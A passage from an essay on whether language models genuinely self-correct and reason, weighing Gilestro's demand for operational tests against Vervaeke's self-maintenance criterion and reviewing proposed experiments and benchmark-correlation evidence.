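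Gilestro also asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving until they match human experts at solving new problems and at predicting their own performance, and to say at what point they would concede that this isn't mimicry. He wants their criterion to be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the result, and consistent, so that a person or animal who met it would get the same credit. He also wants sceptics to set the criterion in advance and accept the result. It is fair to ask the same of people who think models are rational, and Gilestro says they should consider which failures would change their minds.

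### Does the self-maintenance view meet the demand?

John Vervaeke's criterion, autopoiesis, does better than one might expect. Biologists can test for it by checking whether a system makes its own parts and boundary. It was also fixed in advance, since Maturana and Varela described it decades before large language models existed. And it doesn't exclude machines as such, because Vervaeke thinks engineers might one day build one that maintains itself.

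Vervaeke's self-maintenance criterion is hard to apply consistently, because bacteria also meet it and nobody credits them with examining their beliefs. He treats self-maintenance as necessary for rationality but not sufficient, so his test can only show that a system is not rational.

The larger problem is that the test measures self-maintenance, and it is disputed whether rationality requires that. If a machine with no needs found its own mistakes for years without being prompted, Vervaeke's argument implies that it still wouldn't be rational, however well it did. Gilestro asks sceptics to explain why the property they demand belongs to intelligence and not to something else, such as agency. He accepts that a base model has no goals of its own and treats agency as a separate question.

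Vervaeke could answer by predicting, for example, that systems without needs will fail to notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. It would then count against him when reasoning models recover from planted errors, and for him when they fail to. Without such a prediction, his view of what rationality is may still be right, but his supporters can't cite a model's mistakes as confirmation of it.

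### Removing self-correction from the training text

If a model corrects itself only because people do, it shouldn't be able to do so when its training text contains no examples. A test of this could have four steps:

1. Remove every passage in which someone notices and corrects a mistake from a large body of text.
2. Train one model on what is left, and another on the same text with an equal number of other passages removed.
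3. Train both by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding only the final answer.
4. Plant errors in their work and compare how often each model repairs them.

If models learn self-correction by copying it, the first model should rarely correct its mistakes, even after the third step, because it would have no such behaviour to strengthen. If a model can instead learn to correct itself because correct answers require it, the first model should make some corrections, perhaps in words that no person would use.

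Success would be stronger evidence than failure. If a model capable of real self-correction has a 50% chance of showing it under these conditions, and an imitator has a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 for success and 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, for failure. From even odds, success would raise the probability of real self-correction to 91%, while failure would lower it only to about 34%. Failure is weaker evidence because the first step also removes much of what a model could learn about mistakes, so even a capable model might fail for lack of examples.

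The first step would also be very hard to do properly. People correct themselves in novels, court transcripts, recipe comments and the edit histories of computer code, often without using a word that a filter could search for. In an earlier draft of their paper, Schwitzgebel and Pober mention a similar test for consciousness, which the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed in 2019 and designed to stop language models from cheating. They also cite a later paper on the test's difficulties.

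Kou and colleagues found that most of their models improved while hardly ever writing "wait". That is slight evidence of this kind, though the models' training text may still have contained plenty of corrections that were worded differently.

### Unfamiliar errors, long tasks and interventions

Changing the errors is easier than changing the training text. People often make and correct mistakes such as 5 × 16 = 96, so an imitator might well repair one. An experimenter can instead invent a rule on the day of the test. For example, a ◇ b could mean "double a and subtract b, but if both numbers are odd, the result is 0". The experimenter then puts the line 7 ◇ 3 = 11 in a half-finished solution. The line follows the first part of the rule but ignores the second, which makes the right result 0. A model that repairs the line must have compared it with the rule, because there is no earlier correction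 of this mistake to copy. Even if the model is imitating a general habit of comparing lines with rules, it is still checking the line.

The test should include correct lines too. A criterion of the sort Gilestro wants might require a model to repair at least 80% of such errors and introduce errors into fewer than 5% of correct lines, without any hint that it should check. These thresholds are arbitrary, so people should take the test first to provide a baseline.

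Long tasks without outside feedback can show how well a model deals with its own mistakes, which planted errors don't. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. With no repairs, the chance of a sound proof is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the model repairs 90% of its mistakes, the chance that a step stays wrong falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a sound proof rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

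The final score alone can't show that the model repaired anything, because a model that made mistakes in only 0.1% of steps and never checked its work would get the same score. Researchers would have to keep the intermediate work and count the mistakes the model made and later fixed. Ordinary programming tasks are unsuitable, since the model can run its code to see whether it works. A long proof would be better, if the researchers checked it in Lean only after the model had finished.

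Researchers can test whether a check led the model to correct an error by changing the model's text or internal activity, for example by removing a suspected signal of doubt. They would also have to show that the model still solved new problems as well as before, because general damage to the network would also reduce corrections.

### Are a model's abilities correlated?

Vervaeke's views seem to imply a prediction that researchers can check against existing scores. According to *Why Large Language Models Are Not Genuinely Intelligent*, an AI-assisted summary of his views, a system with general intelligence that does well in one domain should do well in others, and language models don't show this pattern. The summary gives the example that models score among the best on law exams but write mediocre philosophy.

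People who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others. Charles Spearman pointed this out in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single statistical component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

Models' scores are at least as closely related. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks, with every pair positively correlated. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an early study of only 29 models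 found a lower average, 0.56, which is still moderate. These results contradict any prediction that models' abilities will be weakly correlated.

Part of the correlation, but not most of it, exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

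The benchmarks may also be too alike. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger general factor than people usually show, but thought the similarity of the tests had probably inflated it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models, and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

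Even a real correlation between different abilities has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". The correlation is deep if one underlying ability improves everything, and contingent if the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

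Epoch AI also found a weaker second pattern, in which some models were relatively good at acting as computer agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, this is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for correlate with scores on the rest. But outsiders can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for the models, because they don't know what the models have seen in training.

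Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. These groups are too small to establish a decline, and Zhu's much larger set from July 2026 still has one dominant factor.

The example of law and philosophy concerns a model's uneven profile across subjects, which is separate from correlation. Correlation measures whether the models that are better at one subject are also better at the other. If three models score 60, 75 and 90 in law and 20, 30 and 40 in philosophy, the correlation is perfect, although all three are much worse at philosophy. Correlations and uneven profiles are both more about intelligence than rationality. Vervaeke granted in 2025 that language models have some general intelligence, so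 strong correlations do little to weaken his claim that they don't care about anything.

### What behaviour can't settle

The table compares what three views predict. "Open" means that the self-maintenance view makes no definite prediction.

| Test | Self-correction is only copied | The model really corrects itself | Rationality needs self-maintenance | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "let me check" | Common | Common | Open | Common in many models, but barely moves the odds |
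| Familiar planted errors | Often repaired | Often repaired | Open | Reasoning models usually recover |
| Errors under newly invented rules | Rarely repaired | Often repaired | Open | Results with familiar errors don't settle this |
| Training text without self-correction | Few or no repairs | Some repairs after reinforcement learning | Open | Indirect: accuracy rose without the word "wait" |
| Altering a needed check | Little effect | Answer often changes | Open | Mixed: models use some written checks and ignore others |
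| Long work without feedback | Mistakes build up | Many mistakes repaired | Open | Indirect: unaided review helps mainly where answers are easy to check |
| Correlation across domains | Strong if developers train for everything | Strong or weak | Weak, according to the summary of Vervaeke | Strong |
| Whether rationality requires needs | Not a prediction | Not a prediction | Yes, by definition | No behaviour could settle it |

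Gilestro would be suspicious of the last row. He argues that if "real" intelligence is an essence that makes no difference to a system's behaviour or internal workings, then the evidence is equally likely with or without it, and so can't change the odds that a system has it. He thinks we should drop the idea, as scientists dropped the ether.

This is a good argument against an invisible essence, but anyone can see that a chatbot doesn't maintain itself, because people supply its electricity and repair its servers. Behaviour can't show whether self-maintenance matters to rationality, and facts outside a thing's behaviour sometimes matter to what it is. A perfect forgery of a £20 note would buy as much as a real one, but it wouldn't be legal tender, because the Bank of England didn't issue it. By contrast, anyone who crosses a lake by moving her arms and legs is swimming, however she learned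 to do it. Vervaeke needs to give a reason to think that rationality is more like legal tender than like swimming.
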